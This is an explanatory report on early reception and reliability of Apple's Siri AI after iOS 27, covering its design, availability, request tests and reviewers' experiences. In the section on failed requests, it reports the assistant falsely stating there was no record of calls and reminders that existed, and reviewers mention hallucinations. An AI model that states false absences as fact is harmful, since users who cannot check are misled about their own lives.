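# Early user reception and reliability problems of Siri AI after the iOS 27 launch

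## What Siri AI is and how Apple released it

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, tablets, watches and computers. It runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system, and labelled the assistant a beta, a term for software still in testing. The older assistant remains available as Siri Classic.

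In the first weeks, people found Siri AI useful for finding facts in their own messages or mail. They also had requests that failed or went unanswered, slow replies on the Apple Watch, and changes to search and text editing that some disliked. Judging those reports requires knowing what Apple had promised, which parts of a request depend on a network, and who could use the assistant in September and October.

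Apple had promised many of the same features at its 2024 developer conference. *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) describes Siri AI as the main feature of the new system, released after a two-year delay. The delay was partly because Apple built Siri AI twice. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, told reporters that in 2025 his engineers had a working version built on the original Siri, felt that it fell short of what they wanted, and started again from scratch.

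### What Apple promised in June

Apple presented Siri AI at its developer conference on 8 June 2026. In its press release, Apple (2026) emphasized personal context most, meaning Siri AI's ability to find and use information in a person's own messages, mail, notes, photos and calendar. Its examples were a restaurant that a friend had recommended by text, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and pictures from a recent trip. Personal context can also include other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's built-in search.

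Onscreen awareness is the ability to read what is on the screen and act on it. Someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner could ask Siri what to bring, then tell it to add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri would also look up current information on the web, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse. Users could ask follow-up questions about almost any answer, and a new Siri app would keep these conversations and sync them across devices. Apple also promised more actions inside apps and help with writing almost anywhere a user types, including automatic proofreading.

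MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists sample requests, some much harder than others. To answer "What's the door code Sarah texted me?", Siri needs to find only one message. To answer "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?", it has to work out the date, find a matching calendar entry or message, and infer that the lunch took place. "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday" changes the user's calendar, so a mistake could do more harm than a wrong answer. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a keynote demonstration in which a presenter asked for the World Cup schedule and then for a watch party plan, and Siri fetched the schedule and suggested dishes. The demonstration gives a fair picture of what Apple had in mind, though Apple chose the requests.

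### The path of a request

After the keynote, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and three colleagues explained to the press how Siri AI works. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes them at length, and TechRadar gives the order of the steps. For example, a user might ask Siri AI to draft an email to their friends about the potluck.

A speech model on the device turns spoken requests into text, a step that typed requests skip. The text goes to the System Orchestrator, the program that coordinates the later steps. The orchestrator builds a prompt, the full instruction that a language model will receive, which includes more than the user's own words. It can add what is on the screen and material from the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the user's content that Apple designed to match on meaning as well as exact words. For the potluck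 email, that might mean the relevant text messages and a screenshot, according to All Things How's *How Much Google Gemini Is Inside Apple’s Siri AI*. The orchestrator also uses the App Toolbox, which gives it access to the actions that apps offer, such as adding an event to a calendar. Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device.

The system then chooses which model will handle the request. According to All Things How, turning on a light, setting a timer or reading out the weather stays on the device, while a request for a few paragraphs of prose goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that the device does not handle. The device sends only the data the task needs, and the servers delete it after returning the result. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the goal was to match every request to the model that gives the best response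 with the least delay. Because this is a goal rather than a fixed rule, users cannot predict where a borderline request will run.

For questions about current events or other world facts, the system also uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, a body of information that Apple built over many years and that does not rely on Google Search. A model on the device then produces the spoken reply.

Sending a request to Private Cloud Compute and looking up outside facts both need a network, while speech recognition, the index, the toolbox and the small jobs do not. A dead connection should therefore stop the potluck email but not the kitchen timer. The clearest case is Apple's new AI image tools, which stop working altogether in airplane mode with Wi-Fi off. A message such as "Sorry, something went wrong" does not show whether the network, a server or something on the phone failed, and the message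 alone is not enough to blame a connection error on poor reception.

### The models and Google's part in them

The system has five models, which Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and runs only on newer hardware. Holding all 20 billion in a phone's working memory is impractical, so the larger model uses only the parameters that suit each request, between 1 and 4 billion according to All Things How, and keeps the same selection until the request is finished. The other three models run on servers. One handles most cloud requests, one makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the hardest work, such as complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools.

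Federighi emphasized that Siri AI does not include the Gemini app, Google Assistant or any of the models that Google offers its own customers. But Subramanya said that Apple had used outputs from the most advanced Gemini models to refine four of its five models, the ones that run on Apple's own chips. The fifth, Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, inside an extension of Private Cloud Compute, and Subramanya put its quality close to that of the best Gemini models. Gemini therefore contributed to the new Siri's development, but people who call the product a reskinned Gemini are wrong.

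Apple promises that no one, including Apple, can read what users send to these servers, and that outside researchers can verify this. The promise matters because, according to Scientific American, an assistant that performs tasks across apps needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years.

### Waitlist, beta label and supported devices

Developers could try Siri AI from 8 June, but MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026) reported that day that they first had to join a waitlist. iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?* told users to open Settings, go to Siri, tap Try New Siri and wait for a notification. Members of the public who installed the beta in the summer also had to wait, and BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* warned that they could not skip the queue. It reported a wait of up to 72 hours after installing the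 developer version a week after its release.

At its September iPhone event, Apple set the public release of iOS 27 for Monday 14 September, the same day as its new iPad, Mac and Apple Watch systems, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Siri AI kept its beta label in the finished version of iOS 27, so owners who had never run test software got a headline feature that Apple itself classed as unfinished.

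Siri AI works on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and on every iPhone from the 16 onwards. It also works on the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, other iPads with an M1 chip or later, Macs with an M1 or later, and the Vision Pro headset. The Apple Watch Series 10 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3 support it when a compatible iPhone is nearby.

The larger on-device model runs on fewer devices. As of June, these were the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, the M5 Vision Pro, and iPads with an M4 or later and Macs with an M3 or later, provided they have at least 12GB of memory. All of these devices also get the more expressive Siri voices, and all but the Vision Pro get more accurate dictation. An iPhone 15 Pro and an iPhone 17 Pro can run the same version of iOS but use different models for the same request, which could explain some disagreements between testers.

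At launch, the assistant supported only English, in the variants for Australia, Canada, India, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### The European Union and China

In the EU, Siri AI is available on the Mac and Vision Pro, but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch.

Apple published two contradictory statements about the Apple Watch on 8 June. The press release included it among the devices on which EU users would have Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) excluded it, because Siri AI on a watch requires a paired iPhone with Siri AI, which no iPhone in the EU would have. The second statement is more credible because it gives a technical reason that the first omits. Developers in the EU also cannot test the new Siri features for their apps on these three kinds of device.

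The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says regulators interpret the law as requiring it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launches in the EU. It proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let rivals use the same features safely, and wanted to phase it in over 18 months while Siri AI was already available there. By Apple's account, which is only one side of the negotiation, the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal. Apple gave no date for launching Siri AI on iPhones in the EU.

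Siri AI is unavailable in China, even on Macs. Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor the other new features of Apple Intelligence, its name for all its AI features, would be available there while it worked through regulatory requirements. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported plans to release basic features such as photo editing, with limited text generation and no Siri AI. Mendes (2026), in *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI*, also reported that Siri AI would be left out. The first test version of iOS 27.3 turned on some Apple Intelligence features for China in early November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026).

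For the first six weeks, iPhone owners could officially use Siri AI only in English and only outside the EU and China. Early reports about the iPhone come from these users and contain little information about how well the assistant works in Spanish or Japanese.

### Versions since the launch

| Date in 2026 | Version | What changed for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | First iOS 27 developer beta | Testing begins, with a waitlist |
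| 14 September | iOS 27 | Public release as a beta, in English |
| 26 October | iOS 27.2 | More languages; recall of past conversations |
| Early November | iOS 27.3 beta 1 | Many new actions in Apple's apps |
| 30 November | iOS 27.3 beta 3 | Fix for a privacy fault |

The new languages appeared within days of the launch. In *iOS 27.2 apporte Siri AI en français, mais*, Naït Mazi (2026) found French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in the first iOS 27.2 beta, but warned that this did not make Siri AI available on iPhones in France. French support did help French speakers in Switzerland and Canada.

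iOS 27.3 is a larger change, and it was still in beta in early December. Its main addition is control over Apple's own apps. Godard (2026), in *iOS 27.3*, lists what the first beta could do by voice: schedule a message or take it back, unsubscribe from a newsletter, create a calendar event complete with guests and a video link, rename and sort files, group Safari tabs. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) adds better control of smart-home devices, access to health data with the user's permission, and questions about a whole web page instead of only the part on the screen. Traditional Chinese, Vietnamese, Turkish and Norwegian join the languages. So when an October user asked Siri AI to schedule a message and got nowhere, the likelier explanation is an action that Apple had not yet built, and a tester who marks it as a failure is counting something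 different from a breakdown.

The update also sets daily limits on AI features that run on servers, with higher limits for people who pay for 200GB or more of iCloud storage. Its third beta fixes a known issue that Apple had listed in the second, so Siri AI now asks for Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode before it displays items that an app has marked as requiring an unlock.

Developers received the third beta on 30 November and public testers a day later, and Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) pointed on 4 December to a mid-December release. Some features in the beta may not be in that release. Apple tested a redesigned Health app in iOS 27.2 but pulled it, and the headline of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) puts wider control of Apple's apps several months later. Developers at other companies can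 build custom actions and multi-step skills for internal testing, but Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reports that Apple will not accept them in the App Store until spring.

### Returning to Siri Classic

Users can switch back to Siri Classic from a Siri menu in the parental controls, though not from the Siri page in Settings (Fleishman, 2026, *Siri Classic brings old things back to life*). The menu is under Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions > Siri on an iPhone or iPad, and under System Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy > Siri on a Mac. *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)* (Wirth, 2026) and *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) both gave instructions for switching back in the first days of November, which suggests that a fair number of people were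 looking for them.

Fleishman judges Siri Classic to be almost, and perhaps exactly, the same as the Siri in the previous year's systems. A user can therefore compare the old and new assistants by giving both the same request on one phone. Some people also got the old Siri back by setting Siri to a language that Siri AI does not support, but this has its own inconveniences.

Neither method turns off Apple Intelligence as a whole, because iOS 27 dropped the single switch that earlier versions had. The same Screen Time page has separate controls for writing help, image creation and the link to ChatGPT. Fleishman keeps Siri AI on and the writing help off. To get the new assistant back, users select Siri AI (Beta) in the same menu and then enrol in the beta again under Settings > Siri.

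## Tests with set lists of requests

In a request test, a tester gives the assistant a list of requests and records which succeed. David Pogue, an American technology journalist, gave Siri AI 125 requests within days of its launch and published the results as "125 Tests of the New AI Siri". Lefebvre (2026) summarized them in *À travers ces 125 tests* for the French site MacGeneration, whose readers could not yet use Siri AI on their iPhones. Lefebvre reported that only a handful of the requests had failed.

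Few people who remember the old Siri would have predicted that score. How well it predicts Siri AI's performance on another person's phone depends on who wrote the list, whose data the answers came from, and what the tester counted as a success.

### How the testers chose their requests

Pogue had used the beta all summer and was already enthusiastic. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the final version was out and he wanted "to see how often it gets things right". He ran the test on iOS 27 and macOS 27, with requests drawn largely from his own life. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, a follow-up from 28 September, Pogue (2026) describes requests ranging from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?"

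Only Pogue could judge many of the answers, because they depended on personal information such as what his wife had told him about the plants. But he had used the beta all summer and had a good idea of what the assistant could do, so his list probably contains fewer requests it couldn't handle than a new user would make in the first week.

Two earlier tests chose their requests differently. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June keynote on the first developer beta, using the tester's own concerts, recipes and files. Apple had presumably picked tasks that its assistant did well, but it could not have prepared for this tester's data. Techlicious spent a couple of weeks during the beta period comparing old and new Siri on everyday tasks such as alarms, messages and reminders.

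In *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (Heer, 2026), the blogger Nick Heer reran on the first developer beta a set of Siri demonstration queries that he had tried in 2018. The queries were too old to have been chosen to flatter the 2026 version. One asked for "a romantic place for Italian food near my office". The old Siri had always stumbled over "near my office" when Heer tried it, but the new one handled the request flawlessly. One such success is good evidence of a real change, though thin evidence about reliability.

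### Finding and combining personal information

Most of the successes Pogue reports use personal context. Siri found a loyalty number in an old text message, the number of his flight to Austin, and the apartment number for a party, although he did not say which party he meant. Lefebvre lists the Apple apps Siri can search: Mail, Messages, Notes, Files, Calendar, Contacts, Reminders, Photos and Music. Users no longer have to remember which app has the answer, and Siri links to the source.

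Some requests needed more than a search. Pogue's driver's licence number existed only in a photo stored in Notes, so Siri had to read the text in the picture, recognize the document as a licence and pick out the right number. When he asked where he had been on a certain date, Siri used the location data in a photo from that day because he had not written the answer down. For a wedding, it found the event in his calendar, estimated the travel time and told him when to leave.

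Pogue also selected six PDF invoices in the Finder, the Mac's file browser, and Siri calculated their total and average. This is a demanding request because one misread amount would make both results wrong. In June, Cult of Mac's tester asked Siri how many computers were in a spreadsheet of the tester's collection. Siri answered two, and named two that the tester no longer owned. The correct number was 49. The two tests were three months of development apart, and the requests also differed. Pogue selected the six files himself, whereas the Cult of Mac request left Siri to find the right spreadsheet and then work through all of it.

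A question like "What are people waiting on me for?" is harder to score. Siri drew its answer from Mail and other apps, and Pogue could check whether each item was real. He could not so easily check whether the list was complete, because he would not notice a missing obligation that he had also forgotten. A user may never discover such an omission, whereas they would discover a wrong flight number by the time they got to the airport. These tests therefore work best for requests with one short, known answer.

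### Actions and follow-up requests

Pogue also gave Siri several commands in one sentence. Godard (2026) reports in *125 requêtes pour mesurer la révolution Siri AI sur iPhone* that Siri created a calendar event from a message and emailed a relative about it. It also turned a recipe open in Safari into a shopping list, doubling the quantities and leaving out some ingredients.

The Cult of Mac tester had tried something similar in June, with a weaker result. Siri suggested dishes for a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati, recalled a dessert the tester had made for a party, arranged everything as a menu and offered to write a shopping list. The list gave no quantities, and for the chili it included ground beef but no beans, tomato sauce or onions. The two tests again differed in more than their dates. Pogue's recipe was on the screen with its ingredients written out, while the Cult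 of Mac menu was mostly names of dishes, so Siri had to supply the recipes itself and apparently did not look any up.

Siri handled follow-up requests well in both beta tests. The Techlicious reviewer asked it to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36 and turned them on when asked. The old Siri would have lost track of the conversation once the reviewer stopped naming exact times. Cult of Mac's tester asked about a Phoebe Bridgers concert in Detroit, then how to get tickets, then for a reminder when the ticket lottery opened. Siri got all three right and distinguished the general presale from the artist's own.

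### How requests failed

Jason Snell, who runs Six Colors, concluded from the failures in Pogue's results that Apple should focus above all on connecting Siri to more apps, including Health. If Siri has no access to an app's data, the same question will fail every time, however good the reception or clear the wording.

Apple had announced some of these gaps. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's launch statement that Siri AI already worked with WhatsApp and Audible, but would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, search for homework in the note-taking app Notability or add a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy. A tester who kept mail and notes in those apps would have had worse results in September than Pogue did.

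In more troubling cases, Siri reported that information did not exist when it should have found it. The Techlicious reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called, and Siri replied that there was no record of any call, although the contact had called a handful of times in recent weeks and months. The reviewer also asked for completed reminders about calling an accountant, and Siri found none, although there were several. The call log is not among the apps on Lefebvre's list, which may explain the first failure. Reminders is on the list, so the second failure was either a fault of the beta or a limit on older entries.

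Siri's answer that "there is no record" was a false statement about the user's life, not an admission that it couldn't see the call history. A user who does not already know the truth has no reason to doubt such an answer. Techlicious was therefore too generous in judging that Siri never made anything up and that it admitted when it could not find an answer.

Pogue had the same problem after the launch. In a follow-up post, he logged what he asked Siri over a hectic 24 hours, which he had chosen to show its potential. At a festival in Austin, he asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook, and Siri said it could not find any in his library. Pogue conceded that he had never named Cook in his Photos collection. When he asked for "photos of me at Apple Park" instead, the pictures appeared. He rephrased the request because he knew the photo existed, but someone less sure might have accepted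 the first answer.

Siri also gave plainly wrong answers in the June beta. It misidentified a picture of the Convocation Center in Athens, Ohio, as the Georgia Museum of Art in Athens, Georgia, and it confused two podcasts with similar names. When asked where the singer Alice Merton was playing live, it said she had no upcoming dates in the United States. The question had not mentioned the United States, and Merton was due to play at a festival in Germany on 23 June. ChatGPT failed on the same question, so this error may be due as much to the difficulty of finding tour dates as to Siri.

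### What counts as a success

Several of these results could count as either successes or failures. In Austin, Pogue asked for "the closest food of any kind", and Siri sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. It was a good answer to the literal question, but Pogue was hungry and had to run another block to his hotel, so he counts it as a failure. When the Cult of Mac tester asked about the party dessert, Siri named the right one but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. When the Techlicious reviewer asked for the latest transaction in Messages, Siri first gave an earlier payment from the same day and found the right one only after a correction.

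A strict tester would mark all three as failures, while a lenient one might pass them all. With a total as low as Pogue's, reclassifying four or five borderline cases could double the number of failures or reduce it to zero.

### A test in French

*On a testé Siri AI en français* (Grumiaux, 2026), published on the technology site Clubic on 26 September, reports a test of the assistant in French. Grumiaux used a beta of macOS 27.2, which made sense given the EU limits on the iPhone. The article's full title describes the assistant as adult at last but not yet quite mature, a less favorable verdict than Pogue's.

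The difference between the two verdicts can't be put down to language alone, because Grumiaux was testing a new language on unfinished system software, while Pogue had the released version in English. A misunderstood French phrase could be a fault of the French version, while a missing app connection would affect every language. A crash or a delay might come from the macOS beta. To separate these causes, a tester could repeat each failed request in English on the same Mac, and then again on the released system. If the request fails all three times, French is not the cause.

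### From a failure count to a day's use

Pogue's "handful" of failures is not an exact count, but if 5 of his 125 requests failed, the failure rate was 4%. With so few failures, chance strongly affects this figure. The 95% interval, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small proportions, is 1.7% to 9.0%. Even if Pogue's list were a fair sample of what people ask, the true rate could easily be half or twice the rate he saw.

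If each request has a 4% chance of failing, independently of the others, someone who makes ten requests a day would have at least one failure on about one day in three. The chance that all ten requests succeed is 0.96^10, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one failure. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure rises to 94%.

The result changes with the meaning of "a handful":

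| Assumed failures in 125 | Failure rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least one failure in ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.8% to 6.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.7% to 9.0% | 34% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 3.3% to 12.1% | 48% |

A tester can truthfully report that nearly every request worked while a user of the same assistant complains that it fails every few days.

Pogue's 24-hour log allows a rough check. He describes fourteen requests, from dinner on Wednesday to a photo he sent his wife on Thursday evening. He judged that two went wrong, the Tim Cook photo and the vending machine, which makes a failure rate of 14%. That is well above the illustration's 4%, but the sample is tiny. If the true rate were 4%, about one in nine samples of fourteen requests would still include two or more failures. The log is compatible with the illustration, and also with a rate several times as high.

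The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. If every failure came from a server that was down 4% of the time, ten requests in quick succession would nearly always succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one failure would be close to 4% instead of 34%. If every failure came from a missing connection to the Health app, only people who asked about health would see failures, and they would see one every time they asked. Snell's reading of the results suggests that missing connections explain at least some of the failures. In that case, the average rate describes hardly any user's experience, and what a user asks for matters more than how often they ask.

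### What a list of requests leaves out

The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of requests. Pogue's results come from one person's data, and his habits suited the assistant. He keeps a photo of his licence in Notes and his hotel number where Siri can find it. He had also photographed a barbecue restaurant on his previous visit to Austin, which is how Siri identified it. Someone who takes few pictures and deletes old messages gives Siri less data to search. Someone with twenty years of mail from three contacts called Josh might find that Siri picks the wrong one more often.

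A list of impressive requests doesn't resemble what most people have asked Siri until now. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, writes that for years he used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and, in the car, messages, because he had learned from its shortcomings not to rely on it for anything else. Snell similarly trained himself so thoroughly not to use Siri that he now struggles to remember it. For people with such habits, Siri's failure rate on timers and music matters more at first than its failure rate on invoices.

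Someone working through a long list is also probably on reliable Wi-Fi, which helps with requests that go to Apple's servers. The same list might produce more failures in a moving car, even with the same assistant. Pogue's log is more realistic in this respect because he was on the move for most of it.

Marking each request as a success or failure also doesn't record delay. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the new assistant really capable but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which ought to be instant. A test list would count that request as a success, even though pressing the pause button would have been quicker. In the beta tests, playing a new single took longer than the Cult of Mac tester expected, perhaps because of the Mac's older Music app, and Techlicious found that questions that needed the web were the slowest, though only slightly.

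A single mark also hides repeated attempts. In July, Tsai (2026) quoted a beta user who often got the message "Uh oh, something went wrong", with no explanation. Sometimes this user asked a question by voice, got an error, and typed the same question into the Siri app a few seconds later. A tester has to decide whether to score the first attempt or the last. If 4% of requests fail at first and half of those work on a second try, a tester who scores first attempts will report a 4% failure rate, and one who scores last attempts will report 2%.

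These tests would be easy to improve. A tester could write the list before using the assistant, repeat each request several times on different days and connections, and record the response time as well as the outcome. Results from five people with different phones and habits, each using 25 requests of their own, would be more informative about Siri AI than another 125 requests from one enthusiast.

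## Reviewers who used Siri AI for weeks

Reviewers who used Siri AI on their own devices for weeks or months could notice when a command that had worked before later failed. Request tests usually can't catch this because they try each request only once. The reviewers mostly agree that Siri AI is good at finding things, but disagree about how much people can rely on it.

### Viticci's verdict after three months

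Federico Viticci had used iOS 27 for three months when MacStories published his review in September. His work revolves around AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and Siri AI did not impress him at first. He warns that results can be "hit or miss", depending largely on how much a user asks of it.

The reviewer no longer uses ChatGPT for quick questions, such as an actor's age while he is watching a film or the meaning of a word, because Siri AI's answers are fast and short. He still prefers ChatGPT for anything harder, saying it reasons better, and he considers Apple's models subpar compared with competitors'. In passages that Tsai quotes, he also complains that Siri AI has no agent mode, so it can't take over the longer jobs he gives to other software. He finds the Siri app extremely barebones, with a design about two years behind other chatbots.

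He came to like Siri AI for what it can do inside apps. It can act in Apple's own apps and compatible third-party ones in ways that no rival's agent can, though the actions are simple and he admits the results aren't always perfect. He still calls it undeniably a better Siri for "Siri-type tasks" than ever before, and says the difference is dramatic for anyone who goes back to the old one. He found it good enough as an everyday assistant, but not as a replacement for the tools he works with.

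Tsai also quoted Viticci in July about unexplained "something went wrong" errors in the beta, so those complaints and the September review come from the same person. In his July MacStories essay, *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" for him. By September he listed it among three advantages that no other company could match. He may have been describing Apple's design more than his own results, but the change in tone suggests that the feature improved over the summer.

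He lives in Italy and has Siri AI only through an American Apple account and a US region setting, as he explains in one of MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*. The assistant does not speak Italian, so if many of his messages and notes are in Italian, personal context may work less well for him than for someone whose mail and texts are all in English.

Dan Moren had more luck with his own data. His *iOS 27 Review* (2026), written after months on the beta, describes several requests he would never have tried with the old Siri. On a long drive alone, he wanted an old episode about the American Revolution from *The Rest Is History*, a podcast he doesn't subscribe to. He asked for it through CarPlay, which connects the phone to the car's controls and screen. Siri reported one match and played it when he said "Play that". He also asked about a pool party that his wife had mentioned in a text.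 Siri gave him the date and the guests, and worked out who one ambiguously named guest was because the name appeared near that of the guest's partner.

Siri did less well when Moren asked through his AirPods how far away a downtown skyscraper was. It plotted directions to the building. He also warns of hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, and says Siri AI isn't exactly fast.

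### The Podfeet log

*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), published on 30 October, describes how a podcaster who relies on Siri during long walks was sometimes delighted by Siri AI and sometimes found that it failed.

The first entry is a success. While recording a video about an app called Blip, the podcaster vaguely remembered having donated to it and asked Siri to check. In a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email dated 23 July 2025 and a reminder to donate, marked complete on 27 July, either of which would have answered the question. The reminder has the later date presumably because the podcaster was slow to tick it off.

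Another question was when a new HomeView, Apple's smart home display, would arrive. Siri replied that the order was for store pickup on 13 November, between 10:45 and 11:00 a.m. It also linked to the email with the order number and said the order included two displays, one pink and one gray.

The podcaster said commands on walks had become "very hit or miss" with the new Siri. The podcaster often asks for a reminder to look something up after getting home. Siri usually creates it and sets it to appear on arrival, but sometimes it says to unlock the iPhone first, even though the podcaster is wearing an unlocked Apple Watch. There is no pattern to when this happens.

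Messages through the chat app Telegram also usually worked, but Siri had recently started to reply sometimes that it couldn't send a Telegram. The podcaster wondered whether it was confusing the app with Western Union telegrams.

Opening the garage door is the clearest step backward. The podcaster presses the Watch's crown and gives the command from one house away. With the old Siri, the door started to move within a few seconds, but now the podcaster has to keep holding the crown for a full second after speaking, or Siri doesn't register the command. Even when it does, the command takes another 5 to 10 seconds to reach HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling devices in the home. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026), who uses Siri mainly for timers and reminders, was also annoyed by slow replies on the Watch.

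The podcaster wanted to dictate a note with pauses to think. Siri suggested Voice Control, an accessibility feature for operating a device by speech, but could not turn it on. When the podcaster turned it on, Voice Control filled the note with nonsense such as "Beta test testing coated". Siri AI was only partly responsible for the failure, since it recommended Voice Control for the job but did not transcribe the words itself.

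The podcaster had two problems on the Mac. The first involved TextExpander, an app that replaces short codes with longer text. After the podcaster opened Siri with a keyboard shortcut, TextExpander pasted whatever was on the clipboard instead. The podcaster is 98% certain that Siri is the cause, although TextExpander's makers had not yet replied. The second problem was that selecting an old conversation in the Siri app sometimes opened the windows of unrelated apps. Another person reproduced this and the podcaster reported it to Apple. The problem was gone in macOS 27.2.

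The most welcome surprise was help the podcaster hadn't asked for. When the podcaster phoned a Las Vegas hotel to change a booking, the confirmation number, taken from an email, appeared on the call screen while the phone was still ringing.

In one entry, a HomePod mini, Apple's small speaker, responded to a sarcastic "great job" with thanks, as if the praise were sincere. Apple had not yet brought Siri AI to its speakers, so the reply presumably came from the old Siri and shouldn't be counted among Siri AI's results.

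Siri got all three pieces of information in the log right, each from the podcaster's own mail or reminders, but the three kinds of command given on walks were all unreliable or slow.

### Silence and the wrong device

In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (BGR, 8 November), Persaud (2026) also reports good results with personal information. Siri found her vacation dates and the name of the resort in her email within seconds. With the booking open on her screen, she asked about the airport transfer. Siri found a friend's group chat message saying the transfer was free, then opened a new message so Persaud could check that it was booked.

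Her main complaint is that Siri sometimes doesn't respond. She opens it, sees the bubble that shows it is active, asks her question and hears nothing. This happens often enough for her to call it a trend. Without an error message, she can't tell whether Siri missed her question, is still working on it or has failed.

Sometimes the wrong device responds. Even when she speaks quietly into her Watch, her iPhone responds instead if it is too close, which can include being in another room. She can only prevent this by pressing and holding the Watch's crown. At other times the Watch doesn't respond even when the phone is nowhere in sight, and she has ended up shouting "Hey Siri!" at it in the street.

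Persaud finds Google's Gemini more reliable. With a Pixel Watch 5 and a Pixel 11 Pro phone, it picks the device she is speaking to more often than Siri AI does, and it rarely fails to respond. She ranks Siri AI behind Gemini overall, though she thinks it is improving. Her comparison covers the two companies' microphones and watches as well as their assistants, so it is a fair judgment for a buyer but doesn't show that Apple's language models are at fault. She also had the wrong-device problem with the old Siri, so Apple didn't introduce it with Siri AI, but hasn't fixed it.

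### Favorable verdicts from the beta period

Benjamin Mayo was much happier with Siri AI during the summer, although he later published a list of complaints. In *The New Siri AI*, Mayo (2026) calls the assistant "reliably intelligent" and competent enough to replace other chatbots in his everyday use. He admits it has bugs and glitches and finds Apple's dictation still a little behind, but says the language model usually interprets his requests correctly even when the transcript is wrong.

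Mayo praises Siri AI's actions, but it can do something in an app only if a developer has built that action, and this applies to Apple's own apps and system settings too. If the action exists, Siri finds and uses it fairly dependably. If not, it says it can't help and often lists the steps for the user to follow. It can look at the screen but can't press the buttons. Still, Mayo uses Calendar and Reminders more than ever, because he can look at a place in Maps and tell Siri to put it in his calendar for the weekend. Filling in the details by hand had never seemed worth the effort.

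Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, reports no failures after more than a month with the beta. He had wanted Siri to answer questions about almost anything, hold a conversation, and work the same way on every Apple device, and he says it does all three. But these are mostly wishes for features to exist, and an assistant could fulfill the first two and still fail to respond once a day. The third is harder to reconcile with later experience, since podfeet and Persaud both had trouble with the Watch.

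Christoffel calls himself a casual AI user and guesses that this makes him similar to the average iPhone owner. His use of AI may be typical, but his use of Apple products is less so, since he writes about them for a living and installed the test software in the summer. Another enthusiastic summer verdict, Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026), followed just over a month of daily use on an iPhone Air.

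### Why the verdicts differ

| Reviewer | Published in 2026 | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | Beta period | Trivia, calendar, reminders | Anything without a built-in action |
| Christoffel | 23 July | World knowledge, conversation | Nothing reported |
| Moren | 14 September | Podcast, party, flight details | Some misunderstandings |
| Viticci | September | Quick facts, actions in apps | Harder questions, long tasks |
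| podfeet | 30 October | Finding a donation, an order, a booking | Commands on walks, dictation |
| Persaud | 8 November | Finding trip details | Silence, wrong device, the Watch |

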